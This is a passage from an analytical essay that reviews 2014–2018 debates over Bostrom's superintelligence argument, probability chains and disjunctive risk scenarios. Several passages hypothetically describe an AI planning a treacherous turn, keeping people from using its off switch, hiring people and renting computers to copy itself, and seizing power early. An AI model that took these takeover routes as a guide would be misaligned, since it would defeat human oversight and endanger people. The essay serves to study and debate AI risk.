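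Bensinger replied that the argument doesn't need a single quantity. Chalmers had also stated it in terms of programming ability. In that version, if systems that program well can build systems that program better, and other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, then all these abilities should explode. Bensinger asked whether gains in programming would accelerate or keep stalling, whether they would carry over to skills such as strategy and hacking, and how quickly. His version is clearer than Bostrom's, but it also makes the argument look like it depends on more assumptions, since a fast explosion needs a favourable answer to each question.

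Davis then asked why a large gain in intelligence should bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power. Davis answered that the much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. He was also unimpressed by speed, since if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things in ten times as long.

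Bensinger denied that Bostrom had claimed that power grows in proportion to intelligence, let alone that a superintelligence would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited. He also thought that speed mattered far more than Davis allowed, because in a conflict the slower side doesn't get the extra time. Bostrom had estimated that it is physically possible to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. Bensinger calculated that at that rate artificial scientists could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day.

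Those figures apply only to thinking. Bensinger conceded that a discovery might have to wait for something like a particle accelerator. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, nine spent thinking and one spent building and testing. Thinking a million times faster cuts the nine years to about five minutes, but the project still takes a year, so it is only ten times as fast. The millionfold figure is also a physical possibility, based on comparisons such as transistors with neurons, and not a forecast of how well software will think. Davis was right that power need not rise in proportion to intelligence. But elephants don't do research or build machines, so they are weak evidence about a system that would, and a tenfold lead in weapons research could still be dangerous.

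Davis and Bostrom disagreed more fundamentally about morals. Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that researchers would solve intelligence while finding ethics almost impossible. He thought that understanding contemporary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could expertly manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and once it did, he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. Davis said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own.

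Bensinger answered that a machine could understand morality without becoming moral, as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He added that ethics might lag behind other abilities because ethical failures are harder to notice. Engineers can easily tell whether a program is getting better at vision, but people disagree about ethics, and a program with bad ethics may be no less powerful. Davis's proposal also has a timing problem. Before the AI is highly intelligent, programmers would have to put ideas like "disapproval" into code themselves. Afterwards they could ask the AI what the words mean, but they would need some other reason to trust its answer.

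This identifies the difficulty that Davis couldn't see, which is how to make a machine act on a concept it understands, but Bensinger did not show how hard that would be. Nobody could test it in 2015, because no AI understood human morals well enough.

Davis also wanted every such machine to have an off switch that it couldn't reach, perhaps connected to a small grenade. The switch would help only if people realized in time that they should press it, and a machine planning a treacherous turn would try to keep them from realizing. Davis conceded that someone foolish or malicious might build a superintelligence that controlled its own switch, and he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence.

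### Lawrence on what intelligence is

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence. Lawrence defined it, for a given task, as using information to make decisions that save energy. He thought human and machine intelligence differ in kind because people can communicate so little of what they think. To measure the difference, he divided an agent's rate of computation by its rate of communication. A computer performing 10 billion operations a second and communicating 1 billion bits a second has a ratio of 10. For a brain performing perhaps a million billion operations a second and communicating 100 bits a second, the ratio is about 10 trillion.

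Lawrence suggested that people became intelligent by modelling one another, and that emotional intelligence may be a product of their limited ability to communicate. A machine without this limit might never acquire emotional intelligence, so it might be impossible for one system to beat people at everything. This challenges the idea of superintelligence itself, but it is a weaker objection to takeover, which doesn't require a machine to be better at everything. Lawrence himself thought that computers with enough personal data could conceivably already predict people's behaviour better than people can, and such a machine may not need emotional intelligence to manipulate them.

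He was more persuasive about prediction. He agreed with Bostrom that the limit of intelligence probably lies far above the human level, but he didn't expect machines near that limit to be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested, because small errors in a forecast grow rapidly. If an error doubles every two days, halving the initial error keeps the forecast useful for only two more days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about twenty. No amount of intelligence would let a machine plan the conquest of the world in detail decades ahead. But the machine's opponents can't predict that far ahead either, and predicting the short term somewhat better than they do may be enough to beat them.

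Lawrence also mocked Bostrom's example of an AI that consumes the universe to check its count of paperclips. He argued that an intelligent agent should hold back and save its energy when it is uncertain. This is true of an agent that has other uses for the energy, but the only goal of Bostrom's AI is to have the right number of paperclips.

### Etzioni's survey

By 2015 both sides were also citing experts. Ramez Naam pointed out in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and he quoted several people who were. One was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought that the dystopian view wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". Scott Alexander replied with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex), including Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder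 of the AI company DeepMind. Alexander had chosen his names as selectively as Naam, but he also noticed that the two camps disagreed little. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and he said that the leading worriers agreed with both points.

Bostrom had relied on a survey he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller, which Etzioni thought unrepresentative. There was some reason for this suspicion. Overall, 31% of the people they approached had responded, but the rate was 64% at a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees typically expected human-level AI sooner. Etzioni turned instead to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers honoured for significant and sustained work in the field. As he reported in MIT Technology Review (2016), the association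 sent 193 of them an anonymous question that March, and 80 replied, or 41%. The question defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of fellows follow:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
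| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni presented the results as evidence that experts do not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, but he had asked the fellows only when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that a distant risk is still a risk. Russell, one of the best-known researchers worried about that risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They added that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that made the book influential, which does not depend on surveys.

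They also compared his results with Müller and Bostrom's and found them similar, according to a notice from FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 and thought superintelligence would probably follow within another thirty years. Someone with those views could easily have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant after 2041. Etzioni responded constructively and apologized, and the magazine's editors added his response to the end of the article.

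The 20 fellows who answered "never" rejected a premise of Bostrom's argument, though it isn't clear from Etzioni's question which one. The other 60, three-quarters of those who replied, expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. In later surveys, researchers were asked directly how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

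## Cegłowski's six premises, 2016

Etzioni and his critics said little about whether Bostrom's premises were true. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, went through them one at a time in a talk at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). That December the novelist Cory Doctorow recommended it on Boing Boing, and Farrell (2016), in *Frankenstein's Children*, praised it but disputed Cegłowski's low opinion of English-language science fiction.

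Matthew Graves (Matthew Gray on later copies of the page) replied for MIRI in January 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. He answered eleven objections to the argument and eleven more to the culture around it.

### The list and what it leaves out

According to Cegłowski, Bostrom's argument needs six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle reproduce its behaviour in electronics.
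3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could move to a new design without relearning everything at a human pace.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself, and would do so again and again.

Cegłowski accepted the first, second and fourth premises, and at first he also defended the third. He said that someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah. Evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle, but it produced people, who built one. There might likewise be minds that evolution could never reach. He also said that nobody knows how to find out whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. Later in the talk he questioned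 the third premise, because intelligence might not be a quantity that anyone can maximize, but he had more to say against the fifth and sixth.

Cegłowski's six premises don't by themselves lead to disaster, although he said that anyone who accepts all six gets there. They describe a machine that quickly becomes very intelligent, but they don't imply that it would harm people or that it could defeat them. Cegłowski added both assumptions in his parody, in which a team builds a robot comedian that rewrites itself over a weekend and becomes so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing. The robot doesn't care whether people live (the orthogonality thesis), and nobody can resist its jokes (easy takeover).

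Cegłowski also stated the sixth premise more strongly than Bostrom had. Graves pointed out that Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, if feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals, not that every intelligent system will want to improve itself.

The table matches each of Cegłowski's eleven objections of substance to the premise it concerns.

| Objection | What he argued | Premise at issue |
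|---|---|---|
| Woolly definitions | "Intelligence" has several meanings and may not be something anyone can maximize | 3, many possible minds |
| Stephen Hawking's cat | Hawking couldn't talk a cat into its carrier | Not listed: easy takeover |
| Einstein's cat | Even with a body, Einstein would have to use force, and the cat might win | Not listed: easy takeover |
| Emus | Australian soldiers failed to wipe out a flock of birds | Not listed: easy takeover |
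| Slavic pessimism | People can't build a secure webcam, let alone a machine with reliable morals | None: he doubts the remedy |
| Complex motivations | Complex minds probably have complex motives | Not listed: orthogonality |
| Actual AI | Progress comes from data, not from self-improving algorithms | 6, self-improvement |
| My roommate | A brilliant person may have no ambition | 6, self-improvement |
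| Brain surgery | A mind has no separate part that it can keep optimizing | 6, self-improvement |
| Childhood | Intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world | 5, computer speed |
| Gilligan's Island | Intelligence belongs to civilizations more than to individuals | Not listed: one machine can outdo the world |

Five of the eleven concern premises Cegłowski never listed. A fuller list would have helped him, because Bostrom's argument would have had more premises that could be false. It would also have shown how much the argument depends on takeover being easy, because if no machine could overpower humanity, the catastrophe Bostrom feared could not happen, quickly or slowly.

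### Cats, emus and poems about paper clips

Cegłowski chose Hawking as his example because Hawking was almost completely paralysed. He argued that the first AI, having no body, would also have to talk people into giving it what it wanted. He doubted that it would understand people well enough to do this, just as people can't think like cats.

Graves answered that an internet connection is enough. An AI could trade shares, hire freelancers, make phone calls and rent computers to run copies of itself, and if it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay someone to put it there. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to offers and threats. This answers the cat objection, since Hawking himself could have asked someone to pick up the cat.

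Graves's answer about the emus is weaker. He argued that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, and observed that people used to fight rats with clubs and cats but now have traps, poison and birth control. Rats are still common, though. Humans gained their advantage over other species from knowledge accumulated over many generations, so a machine's prospects depend on how fast it could gain a similar advantage over people, and the emus provide no evidence about that.

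Cegłowski objected to orthogonality on the grounds that complex motives may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He thought a paperclip maximizer would very likely spend its time writing poems about paper clips. Graves replied that a corporation pursues one simple goal, profit, through elaborate planning. He argued that an agent that ranks its plans by how many paper clips it expects from each will choose the factory over the poem, however good the case for poetry. He added that complex or changeable goals need not be humane. This last point damages Cegłowski's objection most, because a machine could have many motives and still not care about people. But Graves's agent prefers the factory only because he stipulated how it ranks plans, so the example shows that such a mind is possible, not that engineers would build one. Graves gave his reasons for expecting them to build something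 like it in his reply about Cegłowski's roommate.

Cegłowski's roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, did nothing but lie around and play *World of Warcraft*. The roommate is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent agent wants to improve itself, but not to Bostrom's claim about many goals. Graves took him as a sign that engineers might be able to build AI with limited ambitions, but doubted that they would do so by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems and maximization is easier to specify than laziness. The machine's ambition may not matter much for self-improvement, since its owners can tell it to work on AI.

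### Webcams and morals

Cegłowski expected that any attempt to program good values would go wrong. He cited Ethereum, a project for turning contracts into software, where someone exploited a design flaw and drained tens of millions of dollars. Code that experts have checked and used for years can still contain crippling errors, and Bostrom's machine would have to keep its values while rewriting itself thousands of times.

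This is a reason to worry more, because if superintelligence is possible and nobody can make it safe, the danger is greater than Bostrom thought. Graves agreed that no one should try to "solve ethics" and get everything right the first time. He preferred research on systems that carry out limited tasks, have little effect on anything else and let people correct them. Such systems would need less perfect code, but somebody would still have to write the part that makes them accept correction, and Cegłowski's warning about the webcam applies to that part too.

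### Could an AI find a part to improve?

Cegłowski's best objection to recursive self-improvement is an analogy with brain surgery. A surgeon can't find the part of her brain that is good at neurosurgery and keep operating on it to become a better surgeon. Brains are too interconnected for that, and Cegłowski thought the evidence suggested that AI systems would be as well. He argued that a fast takeoff requires the AI to have some feature it can repeatedly optimize to get better at self-improvement.

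Graves replied that this is one of the obvious ways AI might differ from people. Suppose an AI discovers that it can replace the multiplications in its neural network with bit shifts, which move binary digits sideways and take less computation. It can patch itself, restart and run faster. It could also design better hardware, improve the algorithm it learns with, or copy its code to build a "child".

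Cegłowski and Graves were talking about different parts of the system. A trained network is like a brain in that nobody can point to the connections responsible for a skill and strengthen them. But engineers can change the hardware and code it runs on, and the procedure that trained it, without knowing what any connection does. Cegłowski was therefore wrong to infer from the network's tangled connections that there is nothing to optimize. Graves, however, showed only that an AI could make one improvement. Once it has found a faster way to multiply, its next gain has to come from somewhere else. Graves conceded in a note that better hardware and software "can only get you so far", and in another that nobody yet knew how an AI could build a child AI without changing what it cares about. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals might hesitate to build one.

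The objection from actual AI concerns the source of those further gains. Cegłowski observed that the successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data. To improve itself, an AI would then have to retrain on even more data, which it couldn't get through cleverness alone, so data would be a bottleneck.

Graves said that this might or might not be true, but that people should start on the problem now either way, because it was important and there was useful research to do. That is a reasonable defence of his institute's work, but it doesn't answer the objection. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, offered a better answer. It had learned partly from games against itself, so for Go, at least, a program could make its own data. This was possible because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Nothing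 comparable existed for diplomacy or biology, so Cegłowski's doubt about general self-improvement, which research after 2020 would test, was a good one in 2016.

### How long would it need to grow up?

Children need years of contact with the world before they can do much, and Cegłowski saw no reason to think an AI could skip this stage. It would have to watch events that take seconds or longer and learn from people who talk at human speed. He added that more intelligent animal species take longer to develop, so people might have to babysit an AI for decades.

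Graves replied with the example of an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years, which comes to 100,000 visits. He estimated that Britain's National Health Service sees about that many people in 3.6 hours. A year contains some 2,400 such periods, so a system trained on one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience.

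He also used AlphaGo as an example. It was about two years old when it beat the 33-year-old Lee, and Cegłowski guessed that the two had played about as many games. His guess was far too low for AlphaGo, which had played millions of games against itself. The correction supports his argument about speed, because it means the program fitted many human lifetimes of play into its two years. But it also means AlphaGo needed far more practice than a person does, which is a problem wherever practice is slow or expensive.

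Graves's doctor example shows that a machine can learn from many people's experience at once. This works only when the experience already exists, not when someone has to run a trial and wait for the result.

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much of this waiting each new generation of AI has to repeat. Suppose that designing a new system takes one week and training it takes 25. If the AI becomes able to design its successor instantly, the cycle falls only from 26 weeks to 25. Cegłowski's fifth premise is that the new design won't have to relearn everything at a human pace, and he was right to single it out. If training stays slow, an explosion in days is very unlikely, but one that takes several years is still possible. Decades of babysitting are possible too, but his only evidence for them was the comparison with animals.

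### The castaways

Cegłowski thought people who fear AI mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a civilization and its culture. One of his examples was *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways, one of them a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. He also said that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip again.

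This is close to Hanson's argument that an AI project would depend on outsiders for most of what it needs. Graves thought Cegłowski had it backwards, because digital minds should be better than people at pooling their intelligence. He suggested imagining an Einstein on each blade of a server, so that one rack holds several villages of them. When one learns a skill, the others can have it at once, and new hardware means new Einsteins without hiring or schooling. They would also begin with everything humanity has written down.

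That deals with the shortage of minds and knowledge, but Intel's designers would be stuck on the island mainly because it has no factories, power stations or suppliers. A rack of Einsteins couldn't make its own chips either. Unlike the designers, though, it could buy what it needs from people for as long as they were willing to sell, as in Graves's reply about the cats. Cegłowski's objection makes it hard to believe that a new AI could quickly do without humanity. It is less reassuring about an AI that keeps trading with people and gradually gains power over them, since such an AI could use their factories.

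### Religion as an objection

The second half of the talk is about believers. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will come in two years. Their arguments may be irrefutable, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and from all your experience you would conclude that they are a cult. He thought the fear of superintelligence also looked bad from this outside view. It offers committed atheists an omnipotent and omniscient God whom they build themselves and who will be either benevolent or the Devil. It also has an urgent message, a request for money and, by his count, four separate routes to immortality. Lanier had made a similar comparison two years earlier, and Kevin Kelly would call superhuman AI a myth in 2017.

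Cegłowski took his caution from Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted on Slate Star Codex. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, a false argument could convince him as easily as a true one, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true.

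Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred beliefs that resemble a doomsday religion is true. Before hearing any arguments for such a belief, you should give it a 1% chance. If you are 20 times as likely to meet arguments this good when the belief is true as when it is false, hearing them should raise your estimate to about 17%. If you are equally likely to meet them either way, your estimate should stay at 1%, which would still be a high chance of human extinction. The resemblance to religion helps set the starting estimate, but it isn't a measure of how good the arguments are.

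Graves accepted that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea, but argued that it matters little once you have heard the reasons. People who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost their money. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. He relied on a principle from Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, that someone who fully knows an argument learns little more from the credentials of the person who made it. But Yudkowsky added that the listener must have enough technical ability to follow the argument. Cegłowski called himself an "incredibly persuadable person" who used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home from the airport and pull over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. The outside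 view is sensible for someone so easily persuaded.

Alexander's argument doesn't support Cegłowski's conclusion, though. Alexander rejected Velikovsky's arguments because he trusted archaeology professors, who agreed with one another. AI researchers in 2016 did not agree about the danger, and three-quarters of the fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence eventually. Alexander was also glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

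Some of the religious features would be there even if the danger were real, because people who had discovered a genuine threat to humanity would also call it urgent and ask for money. The four kinds of immortality are better evidence of wishful thinking, but they give more reason to distrust promises about AI than warnings about it.

Cegłowski began his talk with an example that fits his method badly. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the risk rather than dismissing the idea for sounding like a prophecy, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He said they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions, whereas the study of the mind today is like alchemy in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can do the same calculation for AI, and the risk is unknown rather than silly.

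Graves also answered the rest of the outside arguments, some of them in a sentence or two.

| Cegłowski's charge | Graves's reply |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity: believers think trillions of lives depend on them | Pivotal times are rare, but farming and industry show that they happen |
| Megalomania: they want to take over the world before AI does | Developers should give the first advanced systems modest goals |
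| "Transhuman voodoo": they must also accept nanotechnology and galactic conquest | People can worry about AI and reject both |
| Comic-book ethics: a few heroes save everyone | The field needs more researchers, whoever gets the credit |
| Simulation fever: they decide that the world is a simulation | That is doubtful, and irrelevant to AI safety |
| Data hunger: they want to collect everyone's data | Views about AI risk have no bearing on this |
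| String theory for programmers: nobody can test their ideas | This is a huge problem, so researchers should state ideas clearly enough for others to refute |
| Rewards for craziness: outlandish ideas bring status | Bostrom's careful work attracts more researchers than Kurzweil's |
| "AI cosplay": they manipulate people as they imagine an AI would | They may be no worse than other programmers, and their character is not evidence about the risk |
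| Alchemy: nobody understands the mind yet | A machine may solve problems without anyone understanding consciousness |

Cegłowski cared most about the harm people were already doing with AI, especially through surveillance, and feared that a "crazy idea" was distracting the industry from it. Graves expected attention to one danger to draw attention to the others, but neither of them offered any evidence.

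Cegłowski's comparison with religion has lasted better than his substantive objections. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) returned to the talk for this comparison, and Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, compared prophets of AI doom to religious prophets. In September 2026, a Palantir executive called belief in AI doom "a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

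### Graves's own list

Graves finished with five propositions and said that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them:

1. A system can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
3. Computational ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
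4. Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that approximately maximize an assigned objective.
5. Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem solver without them.

This is a better list than Cegłowski's. It leaves out what everyone accepted and includes the claims about values and power that his six premises omit. It also supports his complaint that the case rests on many assumptions, since a defender of the argument had named five and said that losing any of them would change his view. The third assumption was the most open to doubt. In his reply, Graves had shown that self-improvement was possible, but not that it would double an AI's abilities in weeks, and Cegłowski's points about data and training time were good reasons to doubt that it would.

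## Shermer's chain of ifs and the dispute over multiplying probabilities, 2016–2018

Cegłowski and Graves argued about particular premises, but Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected to how many there were. In *Apocalypse A.I.*, a column for *Scientific American*, Shermer (2017) wrote that every doomsday scenario involves a long sequence of "if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse.

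He took his example from a 2014 article by Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol. In the passage Shermer quotes, humanity may well have a problem if all of the following happen:

1. People build AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It then succeeds in improving itself to produce a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, accidentally or maliciously.
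5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". Neither he nor Shermer put a probability on any of the steps. Five steps alone don't make an outcome improbable, because the number of steps matters less than how doubtful each one is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 3% chance. At 80% per step, the chain has a 33% chance, and at 90% it has a 59% chance.

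Shermer did give reasons to doubt some of the steps. He thought AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage, such as the "big red button" that DeepMind had worked on. He also thought that a computer would need emotions to want something, and that people could then punish it for behaving badly. Finally, he cited the "zero percent" success rate of apocalyptic predictions. Those failures are a reason for caution, but the record could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would survive to add it.

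### Torres's reply

In October 2017, the philosopher Émile P. Torres replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to a longer article that Shermer had written for *Skeptic*. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) disputed several links in Shermer's chain but did not discuss the chain as a whole.

Torres argued that a machine doesn't need feelings to do harm. A heat-seeking missile hits its target without them, and builders destroy ant colonies to make room for houses, not because they hate ants. Torres also denied that the gradual progress of other technologies is a good guide to AI, since AIs, unlike cars, can create better versions of themselves. To show how little time people might have to stop such a machine, Torres calculated that a simulated brain could do the work of an eight-year doctorate in less than five minutes.

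The missile example answers Shermer's point about emotions well and makes Winfield's fourth step look more likely. The doctorate example is less persuasive because, like the figures in Bensinger's reply to Davis, it includes only the time spent thinking. Torres conceded that no one really knows how probable an intelligence explosion is. So the reply strengthened some of the assumptions, but Shermer could still ask how likely it was that all of them were true.

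### How to multiply the links

For three premises, A, B and C, probability theory gives this rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so neither side could reject it. The disputes are about how likely each step is given that the earlier steps have happened. People almost never fail to switch off an ordinary computer when they want to, but Winfield's last step requires the chance that they fail when the machine is already superintelligent and taking resources. Shermer quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. They might well do so, but a superintelligent machine would have expected them to try.

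Suppose an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 0.8. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 0.26. Now suppose they share a cause, such as how much power a gain in intelligence brings, and there are two equally likely cases. In the first, each premise has a probability of 0.95, and in the second, 0.65. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chance that all six are true rises to 0.41, the average of 0.74 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

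| | 1st | 2nd, given the 1st | 3rd, given the first two | 4th, given the first three | 5th, given the first four | 6th, given the first five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent premises | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Premises with a shared cause | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The numbers in the bottom row rise because each premise that turns out to be true is evidence that you live in the favourable world. After five true premises, your confidence in that world should rise from 50% to 87%. Someone who ignored the shared cause would underestimate the risk by more than a third. But 0.41 is still only about half the probability of any one premise, so Shermer's basic point holds.

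One premise can also make another less likely. An AI that openly seizes resources gives people a strong reason to shut it down, so Winfield's fourth step could make his fifth, that people fail to do so, less likely. In that case, multiplying the separate probabilities would overestimate the risk.

### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

By March 2016, a year before Shermer's column, Yudkowsky had named the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but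 prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

According to the entry, a low estimate might have been reasonable in August. Silver's more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had got through four stages would still face no better than even odds at the next. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because traders in the markets had seen how Trump won and by how much, while Silver could only imagine it.

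Yudkowsky identified three errors:

1. People multiply the absolute probabilities of the stages when they should use conditional ones. Even people who know this don't adjust enough, because imagining that the earlier stages have happened is less convincing than seeing them happen.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so some of the things on their list may not need to happen at all.
3. They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

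The last error can be very large. If the right probability for each of ten stages is 97%, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each stage 70% gets 3%.

Yudkowsky thought nobody should use the method, which he called "doomed". The worst example he gave was a blog post estimating the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Its writer, Jeff Kaufman, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the post explained, and that he knew of only one plausible way to get from freezing to revival. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he set beforehand. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

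Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will get through each step toward a purchase, and he said it works much better than guessing the final number. But a business can count its customers at every step, and nobody has counts for any of Winfield's steps. Kaufman pointed out that two alleged failures of the method, his own and Silver's, couldn't show whether it usually helps.

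Yudkowsky was right about the errors but wrong to reject the method because of them. They are reasons to check whether each stage is necessary and to think harder about the conditional probabilities. Someone who refuses to break the problem into stages still has to estimate the overall probability, and people make mistakes about that too.

### Detailed stories and alternative routes

One such mistake appears in an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Many people who read a description of a woman called Linda think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Graves used this example in his reply to Shermer, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* (Skeptic, 2017). He accepted that his entire argument would fail if any link in it was wrong, and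 that extra details make a story more believable but less probable.

Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned against detailed stories about AI five years earlier. They defended three broad claims: that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100, that if they do, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will produce vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. These claims still form a chain, but it is short and doesn't depend on how the AI would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories is the kind of story they warned against, and showing that it is far-fetched does little to weaken their case.

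Graves made a similar distinction between pathways and destinations. Like Bostrom, he thought several pathways could lead to human-level AI, so it could still be reached if one were blocked. This is a good reason to give the first link a higher probability. But while extra pathways make each destination more likely, a catastrophe still requires reaching several destinations in turn, including AI that far surpasses people and AI goals that conflict with theirs.

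In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) described four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage and pointed out that more than one could happen. Writing for the Foundational Research Institute, Sotala (2018) agreed with critics in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that the usual story of a single AI escaping and taking over has a lot of "burdensome details", and he looked for ways to do without them.

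He argued that an AI would not have to be superintelligent to take over if it had the particular abilities needed, which he called crucial capabilities. His examples were social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The AI would not have to escape either, since its owners might release it to keep up with competitors, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. Even a confined AI could be in charge if its advice had always been right and nobody at the company dared to ignore it.

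An AI might not wait for a decisive strategic advantage before trying to take over. If several AIs are preparing to take over, each risks another moving first, so a weak one may attack early despite poor odds. Sotala therefore introduced a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a risk of catastrophe, defined as ten million or more deaths.

The table applies this approach to Winfield's chain. Most of the alternatives are Sotala's.

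| Winfield's condition | How disaster could happen without it |
|---|---|
| People build human-equivalent AI | A narrower system is extremely good at hacking, biology or manipulation |
| The AI fully understands how it works | Human engineers improve it |
| It produces a superintelligent AI | People gradually hand over their decisions to many AIs |
| It starts to consume resources | No real alternative, since some AI has to act against human interests |
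| People fail to pull the plug | No real alternative, though they may leave it running because it makes money |

Winfield's chain thus includes conditions that the danger doesn't require, which is the second error Yudkowsky describes. But every route still requires an AI that does serious harm and people who don't stop it, so the risk does depend on some conditions being met together.

Shared premises can lower the total probability of disaster considerably. Suppose there are three routes to disaster, each with six independent premises at 0.8, so that each route has a probability of 0.262. If the routes have no premises in common, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.262)³, or 0.60. If all three share the same three premises, the chance is 0.45. Adding more routes that depend on those premises can't raise it above 0.51, the chance that the shared premises are all true.

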